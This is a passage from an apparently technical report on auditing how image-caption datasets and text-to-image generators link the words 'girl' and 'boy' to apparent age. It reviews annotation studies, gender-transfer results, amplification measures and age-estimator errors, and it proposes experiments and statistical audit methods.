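| Attribute | New label | Difference in nPMI |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Feminine | 0.365 |
| Gender | Masculine | 0.251 |
| Gender | Unknown | 0.458 |
| Age | Young | 0.236 |
| Age | Middle | 0.156 |
| Age | Older | 0.155 |
| Age | Unknown | 0.453 |

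Every value is positive, probably because crowded pictures contain more kinds of people and offer more chances to miss someone, so comparing labels is more informative than looking at any single value. People who looked feminine were more strongly associated with incomplete images (0.365) than people who looked masculine (0.251). These labels record how people looked to the new annotators, so the two values do not directly measure the words "girl" and "boy".

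Schumann and colleagues suggest that confusion between "woman" and "girl" may explain the gap, but there are other possible explanations. In one wedding photograph they show, the bride had a box and the groom did not. The calculation seems to work on whole images, so a picture like that would raise the feminine score even though the missing person was a man. Box counts give some independent support to the idea that the old process missed more women. Feminine boxes increased by 32% and masculine boxes by 21%, although some of these people already had a box labeled only "person".

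The new age labels have limits too. Annotators chose between "young", "middle", "older" and "unknown", and were told to pick the older category when unsure, so a teenager who might be an adult would count as "middle". This rule would raise the share of adults in an audit of "girl", whereas child protection calls for picking the younger category when unsure. About 40% of the boxes have an unknown age, many because the box is very small, according to *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022). As a precaution, the released data give no gender for anyone labelled "young", so researchers can't use the new labels to compare girls with boys.

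### Several words for the same person

A website normally gives an image one alt text, so readers can't tell whether another writer would have used the same word. COCO, a dataset often used to train captioning models, has five captions for most of its images, written by different annotators. Bhargava (2019), in *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*, found 615 training images in which some captions called a person male and others called the same person female. Far more images, 12,614, had at least four of five captions giving the same gender and none contradicting it.

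That count misses disagreements about age. In one of Bhargava's examples, a picture of a person wrapped up in bed, two captions use "child", two use "woman" and one uses "girl". Bhargava chose it to show annotators guessing at gender, but the annotators differed even more about age. "Child" and "woman" contradict each other, while "girl" is compatible with both. A count by gender misses the contradiction because it treats "woman" and "girl" as female and "child" as neutral.

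The captions also suggest which people a search for gendered words would miss. Among images with four or five captions that used male words and none that used female ones, 39% had one caption with a neutral word such as "person", compared with 31% of the equivalent images of women. Searching for "man" and "boy" would therefore miss slightly more of the males than searching for "woman" and "girl" would miss of the females. An auditor can measure how many people are missed by adding a sample of captions that contain only neutral words.

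ManyNames took repeated naming further. According to *Run Like a Girl! Sports-Related Gender Bias in Language and Vision* (2023), 36 people each gave one name for a person or object marked by a box, and the dataset averages 31 names per image. They gave the first name that came to mind, and a second group of annotators then helped remove errors. Most of the errors came from people naming something other than the boxed object, according to *The Impact of Familiarity on Naming Variation* (2023).

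An auditor could use the same method to find people whom half the annotators call "girl" and half call "woman", and then compare their apparent ages. This would show the apparent ages at which English speakers disagree about which word to use. The auditor would still need a sample of alt text, because a website's owner may know the person or want to sell something, while an annotator sees only the picture.

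### Women look younger than men online

A difference between "girl" and "boy" could also come from who is in the pictures. If the web has many pictures of women in their early twenties and few of men that age, caption writers have more women they could loosely call "girls" than men they could loosely call "boys".

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, *Nature*, 2025) compared the ages of women and men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. They searched Google for 3,495 kinds of people, from doctors to neighbours, and added pictures from Wikipedia and existing collections. Women were younger than men in every source.

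| Source | How the researchers got the ages | How much younger the women were |
|---|---|---|
| Google Images, searches such as "doctor" | People judged faces | 0.37 age bands |
| Google Images, searches such as "female doctor" and "male doctor" | People judged faces | 0.29 age bands |
| Wikipedia images | People judged faces | 0.71 age bands |
| Celebrities on IMDb, a film database | Birth date and date of photograph | 6.5 years |
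| Celebrities on Wikipedia | Birth date and date of photograph | 3.3 years |
| Celebrities in Google Images | Birth date and date of photograph | 5.4 years |
| UTK, faces from across the web | Mainly software | 5.1 years |

The table follows the article's main text, but one of the article's figure captions reverses the methods for the last two rows. Age bands can't be converted into years because they differ in width. For example, one covers ages 18 to 24 and another 35 to 54. Collections from Flickr, news sites and YouTube showed differences in the same direction. In one set of celebrity videos, 33% of women and 20% of men were classed as young.

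Guilbeault and colleagues tested their annotators on faces of known age and found no tendency to see women as younger than they are, and the celebrity data don't depend on anyone's impression of age. The gap also doesn't match the American workforce, where the census shows no systematic age difference between women and men. The celebrity rows are less surprising, because the film industry may employ younger women.

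For the Google and Wikipedia images, three people sorted each face into an age band, with a boundary at 18, and the researchers averaged the band numbers. If two people choose 12–17, the second band, and one chooses 18–24, the third, a reader can't tell from the average of 2.33 whether the person is a minor. Averages are good enough for comparing large groups, but an audit of age words should keep the separate votes.

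The study did not connect ages with the words in captions, so it can't show how often "girl" means an adult. An audit has to control for age, because in the celebrity collections the most common age for women was in the twenties, while for men it was 40 on IMDb and 50 in Google Images. It would be fairer to take only people who look 18 to 24 and compare the share of women with "girl" in their caption to the share of men with "boy" in theirs.

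### Word lists that erase age

Researchers who study gender in image datasets often use captions rather than the pictures to decide who is male or female. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, call this standard practice for COCO in work on reducing bias. The method requires lists of male and female words. Bhargava's lists put "girls" with "women" and "boys" with "men". This grouping is reasonable for studying gender, but once software has replaced "girls" and "women" with "female", the labels no longer contain the age information.

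Guilbeault and colleagues pooled words in the same way when they studied text. They measured how close the names of 3,495 kinds of people were to a group of female words ("woman", "her", "she", "female" and "girl") and a group of male words ("man", "his", "he", "male" and "boy"). They also measured how close the names were to words about youth and age. For GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI language model, they replaced the word groups with sets of sentences, such as "she is a girl" and "he is a boy". In this model, a kind of person's association with men correlated strongly with its association with older ages (0.87).

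With one childhood word on each side, age should cancel out as long as "girl" and "boy" suggest childhood equally strongly. They don't if people use "girl" more loosely than "boy". The researchers report that other sentences gave similar results, so the correlation may well be sound. But their method can't test whether the two words suggest childhood equally strongly, because it assumes they do.

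Hong and colleagues left "girl" and "boy" off their lists, which let them study "girl" separately. They found that captions with "girl" passed the CLIP filter more often when they also contained a word such as "woman" or "she" than when they contained "man" or "he". They interpret this as a sign that people tend to call women girls. The evidence is weak, since a caption with both "girl" and "man" may describe two people and be harder to match to its picture. Still, keeping the words separate loses no information, since an auditor can combine them later.

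### What the filter removes first

A similarity filter has usually removed most of the original image-caption pairs before an auditor draws a sample. To see which people it removes, Hong and colleagues ran 100,000 images from CommonPool through Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that finds faces and estimates age and gender. They analysed the roughly 11,000 images in which Rekognition found exactly one face.

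Male faces outnumbered female ones by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards, so the female share fell from about 41% to 38%. This shift came from a difference of only 3.8 percentage points between male and female pass rates. Consistent with the heavier losses among older women and younger men, female faces were more common and more likely to pass below about age 20, and male faces were above that age. A second method, which compared the images with photographs of people who had stated their own gender, confirmed the overall gender difference, but the ages come only from Rekognition's estimates.

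A filter like this can change what a word appears to mean. Suppose 1,000 unfiltered captions contain "girl", half of them with adults and half with minors, and the filter keeps 25% of the adults and 35% of the minors. That leaves 125 adults and 175 minors, so filtering alone lowers the adult share from 50% to 42%. The filter multiplies the odds of adult to minor by the adult pass rate divided by the minor pass rate. Hong and colleagues did not link their age data to caption words, so the actual size of this effect for "girl" is unknown.

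The filtered data are the right ones to audit for predicting what a generator learned, and the unfiltered data are the right ones for describing how websites use a word. Auditing both with the same annotators and rules would show how much the filter affects the result.

### No web-scale dataset with ages and caption words

A search turned up no web-scale dataset that links age labels to caption words. Girrbach and colleagues' annotations of LAION-400M cover gender and race or ethnicity for nearly 200 million bounding boxes, but not age.

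The data from Garcia and colleagues come closest, because they combine human age judgements with images that have alt text. Google had replaced names in the captions with general terms, such as "actor" for "Harrison Ford". This probably makes words like "actor" more common than on the original websites, but "girl" and "boy" should mostly remain.

A researcher could match these captions with the ages to get a minimum count of how often "girl" refers to an adult and how often it refers to a minor. People who look 30 or older are clearly adults, and those who look 14 or younger are clearly minors. New annotators would only need to judge whether each person in the 15–29 band looks under 18.

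## Tracing a word from training captions to generated images

Suppose an auditor finds that 60% of the people captioned "girl" in a generator's training data look adult, and that the generator produces adults about as often when prompted with the word. The match suggests that the model learned the usage from its captions, but the text encoder may have learned the word from different data, or the developers may have fine-tuned the model on pictures of attractive young adults. The most direct test would be to retrain the model with only the captions changed.

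Training a large generator is expensive, so researchers usually compare models that already exist. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, tested 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They measured how closely each model associated groups of people, such as women and men, with pleasant or unpleasant things. The choice of dataset predicted how strong these associations were, while model architecture, model size and the amount of data had no significant effect. But datasets differ in their pictures and filters as well as their captions, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the captions.

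Comparing many words within one dataset gives better evidence of whether captions shape output. If they do, words that appear with more women in the training data should also produce more women in generated images. Two studies have tested this for gender.

### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

Girrbach and colleagues presented the larger study at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They started with the 376 million image-caption pairs of LAION-400M that they could still download in September 2022. A person-detection program drew about 277 million boxes on the images. A human annotator checked 200 images and found that 82.5% were boxed correctly, 10% had a box around something other than a person, and 7.5% lacked a box for at least one person.

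The team discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels because, below that size, gender labels from software no longer reliably matched those from people. This left 199,931,986 boxes in about 108 million images.

Three vision-language models each labelled 3 million boxes by gender as "female", "male", "mixed" (several people of different genders) or "unclear". Girrbach and colleagues then picked 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models, and used most of them to train a smaller classifier that could label the whole dataset. The classifier was right 97.2% of the time on boxes held back from training, but this overstates its accuracy on the whole dataset, since boxes on which three models agree are easier than average. It was right 95% of the time on the images that Garcia and colleagues had annotated by hand, and 90% of the time on another hand-labelled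 set.

Two annotators also checked 648 images. In no case did they label a person male and the classifier label the same person female, or the reverse. When most of the person was hidden, however, the classifier sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing, while the annotators chose "unclear".

About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. Only 17% of the images showed both, which limits how many captions could refer to either a man or a woman.

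### How well the captions predict the output

The researchers took 3,710 words for kinds of people, including occupations, social roles and adjectives, from two existing lists. For each word, they collected the captions that contained it and kept those whose picture showed only women or only men. The word's female ratio is the share of these pictures that showed women. If a word had 300 pictures of women, 500 of men and 200 of both, its female ratio would be 300 out of 800, or 37.5%. They left out words with fewer than 100 captions.

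They then measured the models. For CLIP, they compared each word c with a set of pictures of women, F, and a set of pictures of men, M:

d(c) = [mean of cos(x, c) over F − mean of cos(y, c) over M] / (standard deviation of cos(w, c) over both sets)

A positive value means that CLIP places the word closer to the women. The researchers generated 100 pictures per word with each of two versions of Stable Diffusion, 742,000 in all, using the prompt "A picture of a [word]". They counted only pictures of a single person whose gender another model could classify.

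To compare the data with the models, the team fitted a straight line and calculated R², the share of the variation in the models that the line accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the model's result for word i, ŷᵢ is the result the line predicts from the captions, and ȳ is the average result over all words. R² is 1 if every word falls on the line, and 0 if the line predicts no better than the average.

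| Model | Pictures used for the test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP trained on LAION-400M | Pictures from LAION-400M | 0.71 |
| CLIP trained on LAION-400M | Two other sets of pictures | 0.57 and 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | Its own output | 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Its own output | 0.63 |

Girrbach and colleagues call this direct link between a word's captions and a model's output "first-order transfer". Eleven other CLIP models gave similar results. The link is strong evidence that the way captions use a word carries over to the output, because chance is unlikely to produce the same pattern across some two thousand words.

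The prediction is still rough for an auditor checking a single word. With an R² of 0.64, the typical error is √(1 − 0.64), or 0.6, times the standard deviation of the results. If the share of women in the output had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across words, the prediction would typically be off by about 18 points.

R² also doesn't measure whether a generator reproduces the proportions in its training data, because a model that always drew exactly half as many women as the captions implied would still have an R² of 1.

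### What the remaining third may contain

Some of the variation that the line doesn't explain is measurement error. The classifier makes mistakes, and with 100 pictures per word, chance can move a share by up to ten points either way. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, so the captions in LAION-400M only approximate its training data.

The images a generator produces for one word can also depend on the training images for related words. Few training captions may contain "marathoner", but if that word often appears alongside "runner", the training images for "runner" will affect what the generator draws for "marathoner". Girrbach and colleagues left this second-order transfer for later work and consider it the most promising explanation to pursue.

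In Stable Diffusion, the relationship between a word's gender balance in the captions and in the generated images looks more like an S than a straight line, so a moderate majority in the captions becomes a larger one in the images. Yet fitting a curve raised R² by only one to three percentage points, partly because many words that mostly accompanied women in the training data still produced mostly men.

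The text encoder is another possible source. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses OpenAI's CLIP encoder, whose training captions are not public. If those captions follow the same patterns as LAION's, the encoder could account for some of the two-thirds that LAION seems to predict, as well as some of the remaining third. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) found more demographic bias on average in generators that use a large language model to process prompts than in those that don't. Language models learn mostly from text that never accompanied a picture, so an audit of captions alone may predict less about these generators.

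### Captions and prompts differ

A generator may also seem to depart from its captions because people word prompts differently from captions. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) tested whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates the gender imbalance in its training data. They generated 500 pictures for each of 62 occupations, using four prompts that asked for a photo of the person's face, a portrait photo, a photo of the person smiling and a photo of the person at work. For comparison, they drew 500 random LAION captions that mentioned each occupation and looked at the pictures paired with them.

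They calculated amplification as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training pictures. The formula compares how far each is from an even split. A positive result means that the generator made the imbalance worse.

Mechanics were 17.6% female in the training pictures, which is 32.4 points from an even split. Stable Diffusion 1.4 gave these results:

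| Prompt for a mechanic | Women in output | Calculation | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 1.6% | 48.4 − 32.4 | 16.0 |
| Portrait | 0.0% | 50.0 − 32.4 | 17.6 |
| Smiling | 0.2% | 49.8 − 32.4 | 17.4 |
| At work | 35.3% | 14.7 − 32.4 | −17.7 |

Adding "at work" to the prompt turned a strong exaggeration into an equally strong reduction. An auditor who tested only one of these prompts would have misjudged how the model draws mechanics.

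Amplification averaged 12.57 points over all occupations and prompts. But the training captions were much more detailed than the prompts, and 59.5% of them stated gender through a word, a pronoun or a name. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with captions more like the prompts. In one version, they dropped every caption that stated gender. In another, they used a language model to find the 500 captions for each occupation closest in meaning to the prompt.

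| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification | Face prompt | Portrait prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random captions that name the occupation | 12.57 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
| Random captions that don't state gender | 8.66 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
| Similar captions that don't state gender | 4.35 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

About two-thirds of the apparent amplification came from comparing dissimilar texts. With the best match, the remaining amplification was statistically indistinguishable from zero for the face and smiling prompts, but not for the other two prompts.

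Captions that resemble a prompt also tend to use its words in the same sense. Random captions containing "president" included heads of companies and associations, but the captions closest to the prompt mostly referred to heads of state, and the generator mostly drew heads of state too. The same could be true of "girl". A request for a photo of a girl resembles a stock-photo title more than a product name or television series title, so stock captions may influence the result out of proportion to their number.

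Finally, Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions themselves as prompts. Amplification fell to 0.68 points, and to 2.05 points for captions that didn't state gender. Given the same text, the model came close to reproducing the gender shares in its training data.

The averages leave out occupations that switched from mostly women to mostly men or the reverse, because the formula isn't meant for them. Supervisors, for example, were 65.2% female in the training pictures but 18.3% female with the face prompt. Better matching also changes only the explanation of the results. Someone who asks for the face of a mechanic will still almost never get a woman.

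### Marking, and why it affects short prompts

Gender matters so much in this comparison because people tend to state an attribute when it is unexpected, a habit called marking. In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) trace the idea to the study of speech sounds. Linguists then extended it to word pairs such as "lion" and "lioness", where only the female form has an extra ending.

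Seshadri and colleagues found that LAION captions stated gender for 68% of female mechanics but 30% of male ones. Across all 62 occupations, occupations with more women in their pictures tended to have fewer captions with a female word, pronoun or name (a correlation of −0.458). *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* did not find this pattern in Wikipedia and Reddit, so people may point out an unexpected gender more often in captions than in ordinary prose. But the two results aren't strictly comparable, because the LAION count included first names, which people seldom include just to point out that a mechanic is a woman.

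To see the effect on a short prompt, suppose the dataset contains 1,000 pictures of mechanics, in the proportions that Seshadri and colleagues found.

| | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 176 | 824 | 17.6% |
| Caption states gender | 120 | 247 | 33% |
| Caption doesn't state gender | 56 | 577 | 9% |

A prompt that says only "mechanic" is most like the captions in the last row, where nine out of ten pictures show men. Most of the pictures of women have captions with words such as "female" or "she", so the generator mainly learns from them what to draw when a prompt contains those words. With the last row as the baseline, amplification for the face prompt falls from 16.0 points to 7.3.

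In general, let s be the share of women in the pictures, and let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of women and men whose captions state gender. The share of women among the remaining captions is

s(1 − m₁) / [s(1 − m₁) + (1 − s)(1 − m₂)]

This equals s only if writers state gender equally often for both. So adding pictures of female mechanics to a dataset might barely change the images generated from the short prompt if nearly all their captions included the word "female".

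### From gender to age

The same arithmetic applies to age. In the invented data from the first section, 600 of the 1,000 people captioned "girl" were adults. Suppose writers also gave an age, or added a word such as "little", for half of the children and a tenth of the adults. The remaining captions would describe 540 adults and 200 children, so a prompt with "girl" and no other clue to age would resemble captions in which 73% of the people were adults. If writers instead gave such clues for half of the adults and a tenth of the children, the adult share would fall to 45%. An audit should therefore report the adult share separately for captions that give no other clue to age.

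These two studies don't show which way real captions lean. Wolfe and Caliskan have the closest evidence, but they tested CLIP instead of captions. They showed it about 87,000 photographs of faces and had it choose between "a photo of a person" and labels that stated an age range. It chose the plain label for 59.0% of photographs of people in their thirties, but only 6.7% of those of people over 70. So in CLIP, "person" without an age fits a younger adult much better than an old one. The model was less likely to choose an age label for females under 20 than for males of that age, and more likely to choose a gender label. This would fit a habit of describing young women by gender and young men by age, though it is only indirect evidence of what people write.

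An auditor could run a similar test for any age term. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) uses this measure:

M = (100/N) × (number of images for which cos(i, tₙ) > cos(i, tₘ))

N is the number of images that show people with some attribute, i is an image, tₙ is a neutral text such as "a photo of a person", and tₘ is the same text with the attribute added. The result depends heavily on which images are used. CLIP preferred the neutral text for 54% of the images of white people in one dataset and 33% in another, so a test of age should use more than one dataset.

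CLIP may also recognise children's ages more easily than those of young adults. When Garcia and colleagues had CLIP match images with their captions, it did best on pictures of young children and older people, and considerably worse on the two age bands from 15 to 64. One possible reason is that captions contain more information about age when the person is very young or old. If so, captions would help least with ages around 18, where a safeguard most needs that information.

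There are several reasons to doubt that age transfers from captions as neatly as gender does:

- Girrbach and colleagues also tried to measure the transfer of race and ethnicity, but the results were inconclusive because too few captions combined the words with people who were not white. Captions that show how "boy" applies to adult men may be just as scarce.
- People agree much less about age than about gender. Errors in the labels weaken a correlation, so a low R² for age could mean either weak transfer or poor labels.
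- Ghate and colleagues found that CLIP models associated younger people with pleasant things when the test used text, but older people when it used images. Associations with age can evidently differ between the two halves of the same model.
- The strong correlation covers thousands of words. Among 59 words for crime and 42 for personality, it was positive but weak, and an audit of half a dozen person words would have even less to go on.

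It is still reasonable to expect some transfer, since training works the same way whatever a caption describes, but the size of that transfer for "girl" and "boy" is unknown.

### An experiment for age words

A test could begin with an existing generator whose training captions are public. Because there are few person words, researchers could combine each one with several hundred everyday jobs, sports, hobbies and places, and keep the combinations that occur in at least 100 captions. "Girl" with "marathon" and "girl" with "playground" would count as separate cases. Annotators who hadn't seen the captions would judge whether each person looked under 18, and other annotators would mark which captions contained further evidence of age.

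This last step needs a new word list. Seshadri and colleagues treated "girl" and "boy" only as gender words, while Garcia and colleagues used a list of age-revealing words that includes "child", "teenager" and "young" but neither "girl" nor "boy". Neither list captures that these two words convey both age and gender.

The researchers would then generate ordinary scenes from short prompts, have the same annotators judge the people in them, and calculate R² between the share of adults in the captions and in the generated images. They should also report the plain difference, G − T, for each combination, because the amplification formula measures distance from 50%, which is a natural reference point for gender but has no special meaning for the share of adults. Using the captions as prompts would show how much of any difference comes from how people write prompts.

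To establish the cause, the researchers would have to retrain. They could train several small generators on identical pictures and change only the captions. The text encoder would have to start from scratch too, because an existing one has already learned how people use "girl". With the invented data, four versions of the captions might look like this:

| Change to the captions | Captions left with "girl" | Adult share |
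|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 60% |
| "Woman" replaces "girl" for half of the adults | 700 | 43% |
| "Woman" replaces "girl" for all of the adults | 400 | 0% |
| "Person" replaces "girl" in 600 captions chosen at random | 400 | 60% |

The random version is a control. It removes as many uses of "girl" as the third version but leaves the adult share unchanged, so the word becoming rarer could not explain a difference between the generators trained on those two versions. Testing "boy" and "man" would require the same four versions.

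If captions cause the usage, the share of adults drawn for "girl" should fall from the first version to the third and stay about the same in the control. Some change is likely, so the more useful result would be how closely the output follows the captions, especially whether the second version produces about 43% adults or a smaller share, as the S-shaped curve for gender suggests. Researchers would also need to check the pictures for "woman", since that word would gain the young adults that "girl" lost.

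Four hundred pictures per prompt would give a margin of error of about five percentage points. Two generators trained on the same captions can still differ by chance, so each version would need several training runs. The annotators shouldn't know which version a picture came from. Because these models would learn to draw children, the researchers should remove all sexual images from the training data, including those of adults, and should not release the models.

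Fine-tuning an existing generator on the corrected captions would take much less compute. It would show whether a developer can change what the word produces once the model is trained, but not where the model learned the original usage.

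## Measuring the ages that a prompt produces

Few auditors can retrain a generator, and most companies keep their training captions secret. Auditors can instead run an output audit, in which they send the generator many ordinary requests that differ only in the word used for the person and record how old the people in the pictures look.

### Setting up the requests

Every request uses the same template, which should ask for a photograph of one clothed person doing something everyday, with the face visible, and give no hint about age, looks or mood. The auditor fills a blank in the template with "woman", "man", "girl", "boy", "guy" and "person" in turn. A second series of requests states ages in years, so that the pictures for each word can be compared with those for stated ages. If the pictures for "girl" show about the same spread of apparent ages as those for a stated age of 20, the generator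 treats "girl" as a word for a young adult.

Legal limits on testing are another reason to use only everyday scenes. Even then, software should screen the pictures before annotators see them. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2023 that web-trained models sexualised women and girls more than men and boys. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) extended this result to women from all over the world.

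As the prompts for mechanics showed, a single template can mislead. In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026) had a language model write natural-sounding prompts that didn't mention gender, and used classifiers to steer it towards wording that skewed the pictures. In one case, a phrase about concentration raised the share of men among pictures of scientists from 65% to 95%. Age could shift in the same way, so an auditor should use several templates and report the results for each.

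The auditor also has to control for chance. A number called the seed determines the random noise from which each picture starts. Using the same 400 seeds for every word gives all the words the same starting points, so chance accounts for less of the difference between them. Some services don't let users set the seed, so the auditor should report whether it was possible. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) audited eight generators, but they report a fixed seed of 1024 for all experiments in one passage and no fixed seed in another.

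Some requests will yield no usable picture. Wei and colleagues replaced pictures in which software found no face. This affected at most 1.8% of each model's pictures when the request named no emotion, but 29.1% of one model's pictures of fearful people, many of whom covered their faces. With person words, refusals are a bigger risk than missing faces. If a service blocks pictures of people who look too young, the people in the remaining pictures will look older on average than those the generator produced. An auditor should count refusals, blocked pictures and missing faces separately for each word.

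### Recording ages

Annotators can work as in the caption audit, without seeing the requests, but should also estimate each person's age in years. An age estimator, a model that predicts age from a face, can process every picture, while people judge at least a random sample of the pictures for each word.

The average age alone can hide the result that matters most. Suppose that everyone in the pictures for one word looks about 25. For a second word, 20% of the people look 10 and the rest look nearly 29. Both words have an average of 25, but only the second produces children. An auditor should report the share in each age band, with a boundary at 18, as in this invented example:

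| Apparent age | "woman" | "girl" |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 0% | 30% |
| 13–17 | 2% | 15% |
| 18–29 | 70% | 50% |
| 30–49 | 22% | 4% |
| 50 and over | 6% | 1% |

Total variation distance, or TVD, summarises how far apart two such columns are:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(b) − Q(b)|

P(b) and Q(b) are the shares of each word's pictures that fall in age band b. Here the differences are 30, 13, 20, 18 and 5 points, so the TVD is half their sum, 43 points, or 0.43. At least 43% of the "woman" pictures would have to move to another band to match the age distribution for "girl". TVD can't replace the table because it ignores the order of the bands. Moving a picture from "13–17" to "18–29" counts the same as moving it to "50 and over".

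### How many pictures to make

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a generator draws adults more often for "girl" than for "boy", and would care about a difference of ten percentage points. The number of pictures needed for each word is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares of adults. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the shares are 50% and 40%, n is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385. If annotators can't place 15% of the people, the auditor needs 385 / 0.85, or about 453 pictures per word. Detecting a difference of five points, between 50% and 45%, would take about 1,560 usable pictures.

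Comparing more words requires more pictures, because each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. Six words make 15 pairs. The simplest correction divides the 5% false alarm rate by 15, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to about 2.94 and the number of pictures per word from 385 to about 700.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

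p(k) ≤ (k/m) × 0.05

and accepts the first k results. With ten tests, the smallest p-value has to be at most 0.005 to count by itself, the second smallest at most 0.010, and so on. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) used this procedure for ten tests of gender bias. That audit covered 20 occupations, five phrasings and four generations of Stable Diffusion, with 100 pictures for each occupation and model. Its design would also suit an audit of age. One of the newer models, SDXL, had a stronger gender skew than both an older and a later version, so an auditor shouldn't assume that results for one version apply to the next.

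Measuring rare results takes the largest samples. If none of 400 pictures for "woman" shows someone who looks under 18, the true rate could still be above zero. When none of n pictures does, the 95% upper limit on the rate, p, solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly 3/n. For 400 pictures that is 0.75%, or 7,500 in every million. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% at the same confidence would take about 3,000 pictures, again with none showing someone who looks under 18.

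These numbers apply only to the templates in the audit. Four hundred pictures from one template give a precise estimate for that template but little information about others. It would be better to split the 400 pictures across eight templates, with fifty from each.

### Errors in age estimation

Audits of generated faces mostly rely on software, some of which is poor at judging age. Wei and colleagues compared three popular programs on 40,000 generated faces, each requested in one of five age groups. They counted a program as right if it put the face in the requested group. FairFace was right for 71% of faces, InsightFace for 40% and DeepFace for 37%. Always choosing the same group would have been right for 20%. On FG-NET, a set of real photographs that includes children and adolescents, InsightFace and DeepFace were right less than a quarter of the time.

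Most of FairFace's errors put people in a neighbouring age group. Wei and colleagues consider such errors minor because they were studying large shifts between young and old. But these errors are serious in an audit of "girl", because most mistakes about whether someone is an adult would be between the neighbouring groups 10–19 and 20–39. Wei and colleagues also looked at examples and found that generated teenagers and young adults were often impossible to tell apart. Even a perfect estimator could not recover the requested age from such pictures.

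Errors also differ by sex and age. In *Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?*, Novikov, Vranka and colleagues (2025) report that their estimator, JAM, is more accurate for men than for women, and more accurate for people aged 20 to 50 than for older people. The US standards institute NIST found the gap between men and women in every estimator it tested. Novikov and colleagues suggest cosmetics may be one reason for this gap.

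A small error rate can produce a large error in the result when few people in the pictures are minors. Suppose an estimator recognises 80% of the people who look under 18 but also places 10% of adults under 18. If 5% of the people in the pictures really look under 18, the estimator will report 0.80 × 5% + 0.10 × 95%, or 13.5%. Most of the supposed minors would be adults. An auditor who has human judgements for a sample can correct this:

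true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, (13.5% − 10%) / (80% − 10%) gives the correct 5%. The auditor has to measure both rates separately for women and men. If the false alarm rate were 15% for women and 5% for men, the estimator would classify 18% of the women and 9% of the men as minors, even if the true share were 5% for both.

An estimator may also share the generator's bias, because both may have learned from similar web photographs, in which women tend to be younger than men. For example, a face might look equally like that of a 16-year-old or a 24-year-old. If the estimator's training photographs contain nine times as many women of 24 as girls of 16, the most accurate guess on those photographs is 0.9 × 24 + 0.1 × 16, or about 23. The estimator would then classify the face as an adult's because of its training data, and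 the audit would miss a face that people see as a teenager's.

Developers can reduce this imbalance. *Diffusion Templates* (2026) describes an add-on that lets users set a person's age with a number instead of a word. Its developers trained it on IMDB-WIKI, a collection of photographs labelled with ages, and sampled some age groups more heavily because the collection was unbalanced. An auditor who uses an existing estimator can't change its training data but can add a second estimator. *TimeMachine* (2025), which presents a system for changing the age of a face, checked the results with an estimator that wasn't used in training. Two estimators that learned from the same kind of photographs can still agree and be wrong, so human judgements are necessary even when the estimators agree.

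### Requests that state an age

Stating a number is the best-measured way to request an age. Novikov and colleagues wrote 12,960 prompts for ordinary self-portraits, each specifying an age, nationality and gender. The prompts covered 212 nationalities and 30 ages from 10 to 78, with 432 prompts per age. Half were for men or boys and half for women or girls. Three generators made a picture for every prompt, and the researchers assessed the pictures with two age estimators, JAM and the publicly available MiVOLO-D1.

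The main measure was mean absolute error, the average number of years between the stated age and the estimated one, regardless of direction.

| Generator | Error according to MiVOLO-D1 | Error according to JAM |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL Epic Realism | 3.0 years | 3.5 years |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 3.9 years | 3.6 years |
| FLUX.1-dev | 5.3 years | 4.7 years |

Stated and estimated ages had a correlation of at least 0.96 for every combination of generator and estimator. But this mainly shows that the generators make children look younger than pensioners. Within a single decade, the correlation was much weaker. For FLUX.1-dev, the correlation between stated ages and JAM's estimates was 0.38 for stated ages in the twenties and 0.20 in the thirties. Some drop is inevitable, because an error of a few years matters more when the ages are close together.

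Errors were often smaller for younger ages, though not in every model. According to JAM, Stable Diffusion 3.5 was off by an average of 1.9 years for ages 10 to 19 and by more than four years for people in their thirties and forties. SDXL Epic Realism had its largest average error, 7.7 years, for people in their seventies. FLUX.1-dev had an error of 4.8 years for ages 10 to 19, enough to move many people across the boundary at 18.

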